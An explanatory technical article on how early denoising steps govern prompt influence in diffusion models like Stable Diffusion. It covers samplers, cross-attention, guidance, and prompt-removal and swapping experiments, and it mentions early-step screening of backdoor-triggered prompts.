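# How early denoising steps shape prompt influence in diffusion models

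## How does a prompt enter a diffusion model?

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many steps. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, guide this process with a prompt, a short written description like "a blue bird". The network receives the prompt at every step but may not use it equally at each one, and researchers have tried to find out at which steps the prompt changes the picture, and why.

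If the prompt clearly affects a diffusion model's internal values in the first few denoising steps, someone running the model could check a few of those values before running the remaining steps. They could then reject a prompt that carries a hidden trigger, reproduces a training image or leads to unsafe content. Whether this works depends on the details of how the model uses the prompt.

### Adding noise and removing it

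Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the formulation that Stable Diffusion and most of its relatives inherit. The forward process, which training uses, spoils a clean image x₀ by mixing in Gaussian noise ε, an independent random number for every value in the image:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The timestep t runs from 1 to 1000. ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as t grows, so x₁ is almost clean and x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The noise schedule, a fixed list of small variances β₁ to β₁₀₀₀, sets how fast ᾱₜ shrinks, because ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − βₛ) for s from 1 to t.

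Training is simple because the formula gives the noisy image at any timestep directly. The training program picks an image, a random timestep t and some noise, mixes the image and noise in the proportions set by t, and has a neural network predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise ε and the prediction ε̂. The same network covers all 1000 timesteps and takes t as an extra input.

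Generating an image is the reverse process. Rearranging the mixing formula turns a prediction of the noise into an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

At high t this estimate is crude, so the sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into a picture) moves only part of the way towards it and then runs the network again. Ho and colleagues went through all 1000 timesteps, adding a little fresh noise after each pass but the last. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, saw that the training loss depends only on how noisy each xₜ is and not on the route between noise levels. A sampler can therefore skip most timesteps without any retraining. Their method, DDIM, goes from timestep t to a lower timestep s like this:

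xₛ = √ᾱₛ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₛ) · ε̂

The DDIM sampler adds no fresh noise during denoising, so for a given model and settings, the starting noise and the prompt determine the result. Song and colleagues used it to produce good samples 10 to 50 times faster than the original procedure. Research on Stable Diffusion commonly uses 50 steps.

### Three ways of saying "early"

A denoising step is one pass of the sampler. Step 1 is the noisiest, and the timestep t decreases as the step number increases. The noise level, σ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ), is the standard deviation of the noise after the mixture of image and noise is rescaled so that the clean image has weight 1.

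The table relates the three for Stable Diffusion with 50 DDIM steps. The values follow from the noise schedule and timestep spacing that *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists for the model and for the official DDIM code.

| Denoising step | Timestep t | Noise level σ | Weight of the clean image, √ᾱₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 981 | 13.0 | 0.08 |
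| 10 | 801 | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 501 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 201 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The timesteps are evenly spaced but the noise levels are not. By step 25, halfway through, σ has already dropped by nearly nine tenths.

Inconsistent numbering adds some confusion. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses 50 DDIM steps but numbers them from 50 down to 1, so its t = 40 is the eleventh step the sampler takes, at a timestep of roughly 800. Many programs also count timesteps from 0 to 999 instead of 1 to 1000, so their numbers are one lower.

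The first step also differs between samplers, so a result about "step 1" means little unless the model, the sampler and the number of steps are given. For a ten-step run, the official DDIM spacing starts at timestep 901, while the "trailing" spacing that Lin and colleagues recommend starts at 1000. *Align Your Steps* (2024) provides an optimised ten-step schedule for Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose first step lowers σ from 14.615 to 6.475. The 50-step run in the table takes six or seven steps to reach the same σ.

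Lin and colleagues calculated that even at Stable Diffusion's noisiest timestep, t = 1000, the clean image still has a weight of 0.068, enough to reveal its average brightness. During training, the network learns to infer brightness from this remaining signal. At generation time the sampler starts from pure noise, whose average is zero, so the model (up to version 2.1) produces images of medium brightness even for a prompt like "Solid black color". The flaw disappeared when they rescaled the schedule to end in pure noise, retrained the model on it and started sampling from the last timestep.

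### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed representation of an image rather than its pixels. It follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which first trains an autoencoder. This consists of an encoder network that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder network that restores the image. The space of such grids is the latent space. With a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 latent. All the formulas above still apply, with a latent z in place of the image x, and the decoder runs once at the end.

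The prompt goes through a separate network called the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a start token before them and an end-of-sequence token after them, and outputs one vector per token.

CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The start token's vector is therefore the same for every prompt. The vector for "bird" in "a blue bird" can reflect the word "blue". The end-of-sequence token comes after the prompt's last word, so its vector can summarise the whole prompt.

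Yi and colleagues tested how much that summary matters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took 1000 pairs of prompts and swapped the end-of-sequence vectors, so that the words of prompt A were paired with the end-of-sequence vectors of prompt B. The images tended to match B, especially in shape. With "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", the object in the picture came from the prompt that supplied the end-of-sequence vectors, though some information from the ordinary words still came through. Because the vectors of later tokens already reflect a word, deleting that word's own vector after encoding does not remove its influence.

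### Cross-attention in a U-Net

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 the noise-predicting network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent to a coarse grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Rombach and colleagues inserted cross-attention layers into it, and these are where the text meets the image:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Learned matrices convert the image features at that layer into queries Q, one per location in the grid. They also convert the encoded prompt into keys K and values V, one of each per token.

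For each image location, the layer takes the dot product of the location's query with every token's key, then divides by √d, where d is the dimension of these vectors, to keep the numbers in a workable range. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The output for that location is the average of the tokens' value vectors under those weights. If "bird" has a large weight, the output is mostly the value vector for "bird". One token's weights over all locations form a cross-attention map, which shows roughly where in the image that token has influence.

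Yi and colleagues averaged the attention weights over their prompts and found that the start token takes more than 0.9 of the total, even though it has no content, leaving the rest to be shared by all the meaningful tokens. They interpret the start token as mainly adjusting how much weight the other tokens get.

*Generative Models* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion 1 takes in the text only through cross-attention and adds an encoding of the timestep inside its residual blocks, the convolutional units that alternate with the attention layers.

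### Joint attention in a transformer

Newer models have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which treats the latent as a sequence of image tokens. *ResDiT* (2025) describes this change and gives Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as the main examples. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced the architecture of Stable Diffusion 3 and scaled it to 8 billion parameters. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. The transformer uses separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only in the attention calculation.

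That calculation is joint attention. The attention formula stays the same, but *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the change in what goes into it:

K = [K_text ; K_image],  V = [V_text ; V_image]

The semicolon means that one list follows the other. Queries also come from both kinds of token. Each image token therefore divides its attention between text and image tokens in one softmax, whereas a U-Net handles the text in a separate layer. Information also flows from image to text, so after the first block the text vectors depend on the noisy latent and change from step to step, unlike the encoded prompt in a U-Net, which stays fixed. Measurements built on cross-attention maps need adapting before they can be used on this architecture. The end-of-sequence token may also matter less, since T5 reads the prompt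 in both directions and the prompt's meaning doesn't have to be gathered in the last token.

These models usually also use rectified flow. *DiTailed* (2026) describes it as learning straight paths between noise and data, which allows sampling in fewer steps. The table above does not apply to these models.

### Guidance, and why each step costs two passes

A network that simply takes the prompt as input tends to follow it loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). Ho and Salimans randomly replaced the conditioning with an empty placeholder during training, so one network learned to predict noise with and without conditioning. Dropping the conditioning 10 or 20 per cent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse. In text-to-image models, the placeholder is normally an empty prompt.

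At generation time the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + w · (ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅))

Here c is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance weight. The term in brackets is the text-conditional noise difference. With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Lin and colleagues used w = 7.5 for Stable Diffusion. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule as (1 + w) · ε̂(c) − w · ε̂(∅), so their w is smaller by one, which makes it 6.5 for the same setting.

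Both predictions require running the network on the current latent. The latent changes after every step, so the sampler cannot reuse either prediction, and a 50-step image takes 100 network evaluations. Because guidance already computes both noise predictions, the difference between them is available at every step without further evaluations.

Stronger guidance reduces the variety of generated images. In a test on 64 × 64 images, conditioned on an object class instead of text, Ho and Salimans raised their guidance weight w from 0 to 4. The Inception Score, which is higher when objects are recognisable, rose from 53.7 to 260.2. The FID, a distance between generated and real images where lower is better, fell from 1.80 to its best value of 1.55 at w = 0.1, then rose to 26.22 at w = 4. The guidance weight directly multiplies the prompt's contribution, so it should also be reported when measuring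 a prompt's influence.

### One prompt, the same at every step

In the training objective of Rombach and colleagues, the encoded prompt does not depend on the timestep t. The text encoder normally runs once, so the network receives the same vectors at every denoising step. In a U-Net, each cross-attention layer therefore computes the same keys and values from those vectors each time.

The prompt stays the same throughout sampling, so if its influence differs between steps, as when the early steps fix the layout, the difference must come from something else that varies. The queries vary because they come from a latent that gets cleaner as sampling goes on. The timestep encoding also varies, and it can change how the network uses what the attention layers supply. Finally, the sampler moves the latent by different amounts at different steps, in proportion to the drop in σ.

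### Backdoors, triggers and AUROC

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For a text-to-image model, the trigger can be a token, phrase or sentence pattern in the prompt. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) gives the example of a model that draws images related to Starbucks whenever the prompt contains the word "coffee" and otherwise behaves normally.

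A detector for such prompts usually gives each one a score, with higher scores being more suspicious. The standard measure of how well the scores work is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of triggered prompts caught against the share of clean prompts wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging goes from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and two clean ones score 5 and 2. The triggered prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 83. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

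The AUROC covers every possible cut-off, so researchers can compare detectors without choosing a cut-off. Deploying a detector does require one, and two detectors with the same AUROC can reject very different numbers of clean prompts when each is set to catch, say, 95 per cent of the bad ones.

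## What happens if the prompt is changed or removed partway through?

The most direct way to find out when a prompt matters is to run the sampler as usual up to some step, delete or replace the prompt, and let the run finish. Researchers can then compare the result with the image produced from the same starting noise when the original prompt is kept throughout. With a sampler like DDIM, which adds no fresh noise, any difference must come from the prompt change.

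The developers of eDiff-I, a text-to-image model from 2022, switched prompts during sampling in this way. They saw that the model responded well to text in the early steps and less and less afterwards, according to the summary in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Yi and colleagues point out that this finding rested on a single case. Liu and Zhang's group and Yi's group both went on to test the idea on thousands of images.

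### Deleting the prompt for the last steps

Yi and colleagues took 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and generated an image for each with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 50 DDIM steps. They then generated the images again, removing the prompt for the last 10, 20, 30, 40 or all 50 steps. The sampler used ordinary guidance before the removal and only the empty-prompt prediction ε̂(∅) after it.

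They measured how well each image fits its caption with CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, multiplied here by 100. They also compared each image with the one from the full-prompt run, using the similarity between CLIP's image vectors (1 means identical) and the pixel-by-pixel difference (0 means identical).

| Steps with the prompt | Text-image similarity | Similarity to full-prompt image | Pixel difference | Time saved |
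| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 | 31.04 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| First 40 | 31.00 | 0.998 | 0.011 | 7.8% |
| First 30 | 30.89 | 0.996 | 0.022 | 18.1% |
| First 20 | 30.49 | 0.971 | 0.043 | 27.2% |
| First 10 | 28.17 | 0.838 | 0.087 | 35.2% |
| None | 16.68 | 0.539 | 0.195 | 48.5% |

Images made without a prompt score 16.68, which is the baseline, and using the prompt throughout adds 14.4 points. Using the prompt for only the first 10 steps gives 80 per cent of that gain, the first 20 steps give 96 per cent and the first 30 give 99 per cent. At step 10 the noise level σ is still about 5, so most of the prompt's measurable effect occurs while the latent is mostly noise.

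According to the paper's text, removing the prompt for the last 20 steps saves more than 27 per cent of the running time, but its table gives that figure for the last 30 steps. The table must be right, because removing the prompt for 20 steps avoids 20 of the run's 100 network evaluations and can hardly save more than 20 per cent of the time.

The pattern held on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the first 10 of 50 DDIM steps produced 88 per cent of the gain. It also held on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPM-Solver, a sampler designed for short runs, where the first 5 of 25 steps produced 71 per cent and the first 10 produced 94 per cent. PixArt-Alpha, a diffusion transformer, needed the prompt for longer.

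Yi and colleagues also removed the conditioning for the last 20 steps in two systems that use a reference picture, either alone or with text. AnyDoor places a given object in a scene, and PhotoMaker generates a given person's face. The object or face kept its details, but the researchers judged this from a few example images, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

### Withholding the prompt from the first steps

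These results don't yet show that the early steps matter more than later ones, because any 20 steps with the prompt might have the same effect. Ruling that out requires the reverse experiment, with no prompt at the start and the full prompt afterwards.

Yi and colleagues withheld the prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the start of generation, using a guidance weight of 0 for the first part of the 50 steps and 7.5 for the rest. The resemblance to the image made with the prompt throughout dropped quickly as the part without a prompt grew to about 20 steps, and fell little further after that.

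Liu and colleagues ran both versions on several Stable Diffusion models and used FID (lower is better) to compare the results with real images from the MS-COCO validation set.

| Model and sampler | Prompt at every step | Prompt only before the switch | Prompt only after the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPM-Solver, switch after 10 of 25 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 37.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DPM-Solver, switch after 10 of 25 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 53.3 |
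| Stable Diffusion XL, DPM-Solver, switch after 10 of 25 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 108.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM, switch after 20 of 50 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DPM-Solver, switch after 25 of 100 | 22.2 | 20.4 | 26.4 |

So the order matters a great deal. Fifteen late steps with the prompt cannot make up for ten early ones without it.

The last row is an exception. Adding the prompt after a quarter of the run made the FID only slightly worse than normal, whereas adding it after two fifths more than doubled the FID. The number of steps doesn't seem to explain this, because a 15-step run with the switch after step 6, also two fifths of the way through, had a poor FID of 58.6. The prompt may therefore be less essential in the very first steps than the slogan "the prompt works early" suggests, since it can still shape the image when added somewhat late.

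FID compares two whole collections of images without considering the prompts, so a model could ignore every caption and still score well if its images looked realistic and varied enough. Text-image similarity measures how well images match their prompts, and the two measures can favour different settings. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 25 DPM-Solver steps, Liu and colleagues got their best FID, 20.9, with the prompt in only the first 5 steps (with 3 it rose to 29.3). In the same set-up, Yi and colleagues found that 5 steps gave a text-image similarity of 29.7, against 31.3 for the full prompt, so 5 steps are enough for realistic images but not quite enough to match the captions as well as the full prompt does.

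Removing the prompt late probably improves the FID because it also switches off guidance, which is known to worsen FID when strong. Guidance amplifies the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, and that difference is zero once the prompt is empty. Liu and colleagues also tested adaptive guidance, which keeps the prompt to the end but stops computing the empty-prompt prediction at some point, so only the amplification ends. On Stable Diffusion XL, this lowered the FID from 24.6 to 23.3, close to the 23.2 they got by deleting the prompt after step 10. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from ending guidance, and it should not be taken as evidence that late text does harm.

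### A short burst of text

In all of these runs, the prompt stays on or off for a long stretch. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion in Diffusion*, tested a shorter one. They generated images in 1,000 steps, supplied the prompt for only 100 consecutive steps, and varied when those 100 steps began. Then they measured the CLIP similarity between the finished image and the prompt.

The burst had the most effect near the start of sampling and almost none once the image's main content had settled. Wang and colleagues plotted this as curves but gave no numbers. Their image-editing method runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1. *SOWing Information* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test again with the same outcome, but the two papers come from the same group and should count as one result.

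An early burst of prompting still affects the final image, even though hundreds of steps without any prompt follow it. A late burst fails, but this experiment can't establish why. The network may use text less at low noise levels, or the prompted object may no longer fit because the model has already begun a picture of something else without the text.

Some kinds of conditioning work better after the earliest steps. Wang and colleagues paste a given face into the latent and repeat one stretch of denoising so that the rest of the image forms around the face. Ten volunteers rated the results from 0 to 5. Repeating the stretch from timestep 700 to 500 scored 4.6, while repeating the noisier stretch from 900 to 700 scored 1.5. They attribute the lower score to the strong early noise disrupting the pasted face. A prompt doesn't have this problem, since it enters through cross-attention and is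 never noisy.

### Swapping the end of the prompt

Replacing a prompt is a harder test than deleting it, because the new prompt competes with what the early steps have done. Yi and colleagues ran a version of this test by combining prompt A's words with prompt B's end-of-sequence vectors at every step. The resulting images had a CLIP similarity of 0.276 with B and 0.236 with A. On BLIP-VQA, in which a second model answers questions such as "a blue bird?" about the image, they scored 0.444 for B and 0.333 for A.

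They then swapped in B's end-of-sequence vectors only from step 1 up to a chosen step, and used A's own vectors after that. As they shortened the swap, the match with B declined only slightly until the swap covered just the first few of the 50 steps. So a few early steps with B's end-of-sequence vectors were enough to get an image of B, even though the model received the unaltered prompt A for the rest of the run.

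The end-of-sequence vectors have so much influence partly because there are so many of them. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to a fixed length by repeating the end-of-sequence token, so a prompt like "a blue bird" comes with more than 70 copies. When Yi and colleagues filled some of these positions by repeating the words of A, the images moved back towards A. The vectors also contain most of what the model needs. Replacing all the word vectors with zeros lowered the CLIP similarity only from 0.311 to 0.300, while replacing the end-of-sequence vectors with zeros lowered it to 0.241.

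Yi and colleagues also swapped the cross-attention keys and values separately. Swapping only the keys, which set the attention weights, left the images close to A (0.313, against 0.188 for B). Swapping only the values made the images match both prompts about equally (0.254 for A and 0.263 for B). They attribute the keys' weak effect to the start token, which receives most of the attention weight and leaves little for new keys to redistribute.

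The words from A that still affected the image were often colours or materials, so an image might show B's object in A's colour. Yi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the end-of-sequence vectors quickly settle the object's outline. After that, a noun like "chair" no longer fits the outline, but "brown" is compatible with almost any outline.

### Layout first, then shape, then texture

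In *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023) switched prompt words during denoising as a technique for editing Stable Diffusion images. They divided denoising into three consecutive intervals and used the prompt "Two ⟨w⟩ on the street" with a different word for w in each, always starting from the same noise.

Using "balls" in the first interval and "pyramids" in the other two produced a picture of pyramids with the layout and background of the picture of balls. Using a third word in the last interval changed the surface of the pyramids, for example making them fluffy, but kept their shape and position. Patashnik and colleagues concluded from such examples that the first interval controls the layout, the second the shapes of objects and the third the fine visual details.

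Their editing method follows from this. To vary the shape of a basket without changing the rest of a picture, a user keeps "basket" in the prompt during the first and third intervals and replaces it with a related word during the second. The program finds related words automatically by searching for tokens close to "basket" in CLIP's text space.

The evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often the division into three works or how sharp the boundaries are. Also, the new word supplied only the values in cross-attention, while the keys, which Patashnik and colleagues associate with where things go in the image, came from the original prompt throughout. Some of the layout's stability could therefore come from the unchanged keys rather than from the timing. The key-swapping result of Yi and colleagues suggests that this contribution is small, although they tested it only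 for end-of-sequence tokens.

Besides the prompt, the layout depends on the self-attention layers, in which image locations draw on one another instead of on the text. In *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated two images from two prompts and transferred keys and values from one run to the other, once in the cross-attention layers and once in the self-attention layers. When they compared the images' coarse structure, only the self-attention transfer had reproduced the other image's layout.

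In cross-attention, the keys and values depend only on the prompt, so the second transfer amounts to giving the model the other prompt. This did not carry the layout over, so much of the layout must depend on the latent, and ultimately on the starting noise. That dependence also helps explain why a layout survives a later change of prompt. Once the early steps have put the layout into the latent, the self-attention layers use it at every following step, even if the prompt has changed.

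### Cross-attention settles early

The experiments so far compare finished images, but Liu and colleagues also looked inside the network. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 1,000 MS-COCO captions with 25 DPM-Solver steps and measured how much each cross-attention layer's output changed from one step to the next. The change shrank towards zero within 5 to 10 steps. The curves for layers in different parts of the U-Net had the same shape but fell at slightly different speeds.

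Liu and colleagues call these quantities cross-attention maps, but their formula defines them as the layers' outputs, which are the attention weights multiplied by the values. Yi and colleagues studied the weights themselves in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured how much the edges in each token's map overlapped with the edges in the finished image. The overlap rose quickly early in the 50 steps, and in one example the maps already showed the object's outline at the eleventh step.

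This is good evidence that the network matches words to parts of the image early. It doesn't show that the text then stops contributing, because a layer whose output has stopped changing still adds that output to the image features at every step. Liu and colleagues also infer that the outputs with and without the prompt approach the same result, but comparing each step with the previous one cannot establish this, because the two outputs could settle at different values.

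Liu and colleagues' method, TGATE, freezes the cross-attention outputs partway through. It stores them at a chosen step, averaged over the passes with and without the prompt, and reuses them until the end. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, freezing after step 10 of 25 reduced the time per image from 16.1 to 11.4 seconds on an older graphics card. Hugging Face's *T-GATE*, a documentation page for the Diffusers library, describes how to use the method with Stable Diffusion and gives a speed-up of 10 to 50 per cent.

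Freezing did have a price. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether images get the details of a prompt right, Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost a little in every category:

| Category | Normal | Cross-attention frozen after step 10 of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Shape | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Texture | 47.2 | 45.3 |
| Spatial relations | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Other relations | 29.8 | 29.6 |
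| Complex prompts | 30.5 | 29.5 |

Liu and colleagues repeated their FID measurements with several random seeds but don't report doing so for these scores, so any single one-point drop could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for six drops out of six. The cause is less clear, because TGATE runs the network only once per step after the freeze, which also ends guidance, so either change could have lowered the scores.

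### Sufficient, unnecessary, without effect

Discussions of these experiments tend to conflate three claims: that the early prompt is sufficient, that the late prompt is unnecessary, and that the late prompt has no effect. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

There is good evidence that the early prompt is sufficient for Stable Diffusion to produce the right subject in a plausible picture. Using the prompt for only the first 20 of 50 steps gives nearly the full text-image similarity on versions 1.5 and 2.1, and swapping the end-of-sequence vectors shows that a competing prompt does not easily reverse the effect of the early steps. Screening prompts early depends on this claim more than on the other two. If the prompt determines the subject in the first steps, the network must by then be processing different prompts differently, so there is at least something for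 screening to measure.

Whether the prompt can be dropped in the late steps depends on what the user wants from it. The prompt-removal table relies on CLIPScore, which is a coarse measure for this question. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP captures details poorly, and partly for that reason they used BLIP-VQA in their swapping experiments, but they did not apply it to the prompt-removal runs. The small losses on T2I-CompBench suggest that colour and texture suffer somewhat. MS-COCO captions are also an easy case, because they mostly name everyday objects and actions. The late steps might well matter more for a prompt that asks for a particular fabric or brushwork.

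The same prompt-removal table shows that the prompt still affects the image in the late steps. Removing it for the last 20 of 50 steps reduced the gain in text-image similarity by 1 per cent, but changed the pixels by 0.022, which is 11 per cent of the change from having no prompt at all. Removing it for only the last 10 steps still changed the pixels by 0.011.

Deleting the prompt probably understates how much late text can change an image, because an empty prompt doesn't push the image towards anything else. Patashnik and colleagues could turn a smooth object into a fluffy or metallic one by putting a different word into the last interval. If a backdoor trigger changes only the style or surface of an image, and its effect follows the same timing as an ordinary word's, much of that effect would come after the first few steps.

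## Why would the prompt matter most early?

Stable Diffusion's network receives the same encoded prompt at every step, yet removing the prompt late barely changes what the picture shows. Researchers have offered three explanations: coarse structure emerges from noise before fine detail, the prompt no longer improves an ideal denoiser's prediction once the noisy image contains enough information, and sampling fixes each feature of an image within a limited range of noise levels. These explanations overlap but differ on the prompt's role in the very first steps and on which prompts should matter later.

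### Coarse structure emerges first

An image is a sum of waves of different widths. Wide waves (low frequencies) make up its broad areas, and narrow ones (high frequencies) make up its edges and textures. The Fourier transform F gives the strength of each wave. Yi and colleagues applied it to the formula that mixes image and noise:

F(xₜ) = √ᾱₜ · F(x₀) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · F(ε)

Gaussian noise is about equally strong at every frequency, but natural images are much stronger at low frequencies, which carry overall shape, than at high ones, which carry texture. Moderate noise therefore hides the texture but leaves the shape visible, and only heavy noise hides the shape. Denoising starts from heavy noise and gradually removes it, so the shape appears before the texture.

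A wave emerges from the noise roughly when σ has dropped to the wave's strength, measured relative to noise with σ = 1. In the 50-step DDIM run of Stable Diffusion, σ falls about ninefold between steps 10 and 40, so a wave that emerges at step 10 is about nine times as strong as one that emerges at step 40.

Yi and colleagues tested which frequencies recover first in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 2,600 prompts and 50 DDIM steps. The low-frequency part of the latent, defined as the lowest 20 per cent of the spectrum, approached its final value sooner than the rest. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the features inside Stable Diffusion 2 for two prompts. Layout and the boundaries of large objects were already stable about 20 to 30 per cent of the way through sampling, when fine detail was still absent.

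The ratio of image to noise at each frequency can explain why coarse structure lasts longer than fine structure as noise is added. Measurements by Yi and colleagues support this explanation. The high-frequency part of their latents was much weaker than the low-frequency part, while the opposite was true of the noise. However, they infer from their proof that the shrinking factor √ᾱₜ causes most of the damage to the image and the noise itself causes little. √ᾱₜ can't account for the difference between coarse and fine structure, because it shrinks every frequency by the same proportion.

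This account explains the order in which an image takes shape, with or without a prompt. It implies that the prompt matters early only if it mostly describes coarse features, as "a blue bird" does.

### The theorem: an ideal denoiser runs out of doubt

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, give a more general argument, which covers prompts of any kind. They built a detector that examines only the first denoising step, and they offer a theorem in support of that choice. It says that the noises an ideal model predicts under two different prompts differ by at most an amount of the order of

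(1/α) · exp(−1 / 2σ²)

where α, which has nothing to do with ᾱₜ, is the smallest probability that any prompt gives to any image. The bound shrinks extremely fast as σ approaches zero.

The proof starts from what training rewards. A network with the smallest possible squared error estimates the clean image as an average over all the images in the data, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image and the prompt. With the noisy image rescaled to x = x₀ + σε, the weight of image xᵢ under prompt c is proportional to

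p(xᵢ | c) · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The prompt affects only the first factor. The second depends on how far the noisy image is from xᵢ, and when σ is low, it shrinks rapidly as that distance grows.

Next, take the image nearest to x and compare it with all the others together. Let G be the amount by which the squared distance to the second-nearest image exceeds the squared distance to the nearest. The prompt gives the nearest image a probability of at least α, and the probabilities of the others add up to less than 1, so

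(weight of all other images) / (weight of the nearest) ≤ (1/α) · exp(−G / 2σ²)

As σ falls, the right-hand side goes to zero and the nearest image takes almost all the weight. The prompt doesn't affect which image is nearest, so the ideal network's estimates under the two prompts converge. More precisely, if the other images together hold at most δ of the weight under each prompt, the two estimates differ by at most δ times the greatest distance between any two images in the data. Dividing by σ gives the difference in predicted noise, which also goes to zero because the exponential shrinks much faster than 1/σ grows.

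The theorem rests on three assumptions: the model is ideal, the data are a list of separate images, and no prompt completely rules an image in or out. Real prompts can come close to violating the last assumption. For example, "a blue bird" almost rules out a photograph of a chair, so even if a noisy image lies closest to the chair, an ideal model would still steer towards some bird at every noise level. This is less of a problem when comparing a prompt with the empty prompt, as in guidance. By the late steps, the latent is normally close to an image that the prompt allows, and the empty prompt allows every image, so the two predictions can still converge.

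The published bound also has a 1 where the derivation above has G, so it doesn't show the effect of the distance between neighbouring images. When two images are nearly identical, G is tiny and the prompt can still affect which one is produced until very little noise is left, whereas the choice between images that are far apart is settled much sooner. The bound alone therefore doesn't determine at which step of a real run the prompt stops mattering.

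### A worked example with two values

Suppose each data point is a single number, either −1 or +1. The probability of +1 is 0.9 under prompt A and 0.1 under prompt B. The noisy value is 1.

The squared distance from 1 to +1 is 0, and to −1 it is 4. Seeing the noisy value therefore multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by exp(4/2σ²). Under prompt A those odds start at 9 to 1, and under prompt B at 1 to 9. At σ = 10 the multiplier is only 1.02, so the prompts decide almost everything. At σ = 0.5 it is about 2,981, which turns prompt B's odds into 331 to 1 in favour of +1. The ideal estimate is the average of +1 and −1 under the resulting probabilities:

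| Noise level σ | Estimate under A | Estimate under B | Difference | Difference in predicted noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.69 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The last column shows the difference in predicted noise, which equals the difference in estimates divided by σ because the predicted noise is (x − x̂₀)/σ. Both differences fall sharply between σ = 1 and σ = 0.5, as the theorem requires. The estimates of the clean value differ most at the highest noise level, while the predicted noises differ most near σ = 1.1 and hardly at all at σ = 10.

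Zhai and colleagues' theorem shows that the prompt's influence vanishes late in sampling. They conclude that the prompt makes a difference only at the very beginning, but the example shows why this doesn't follow. At high noise, the bound is so loose that it allows a large difference without requiring one. The difference in predicted noise, which the theorem bounds, can be small at step 1 and peak in the middle, so the theorem gives no reason to think the prompt matters more at the first step than at the fifth.

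Each DDIM step changes the rescaled latent by the predicted noise times the drop in σ. If each step lowers σ by 10%, the two prompts' values move apart by 0.16 at σ = 10 and by 0.11 at σ = 1. The early difference is larger in absolute terms, but 0.16 is very small compared with noise of size 10.

A stronger preference in the prompt delays the collapse surprisingly little. Under prompt B, the two values become equally probable at σ = 0.95. If B gave +1 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, that point would move only to σ = 0.54, because it depends on the logarithm of the prompt's odds.

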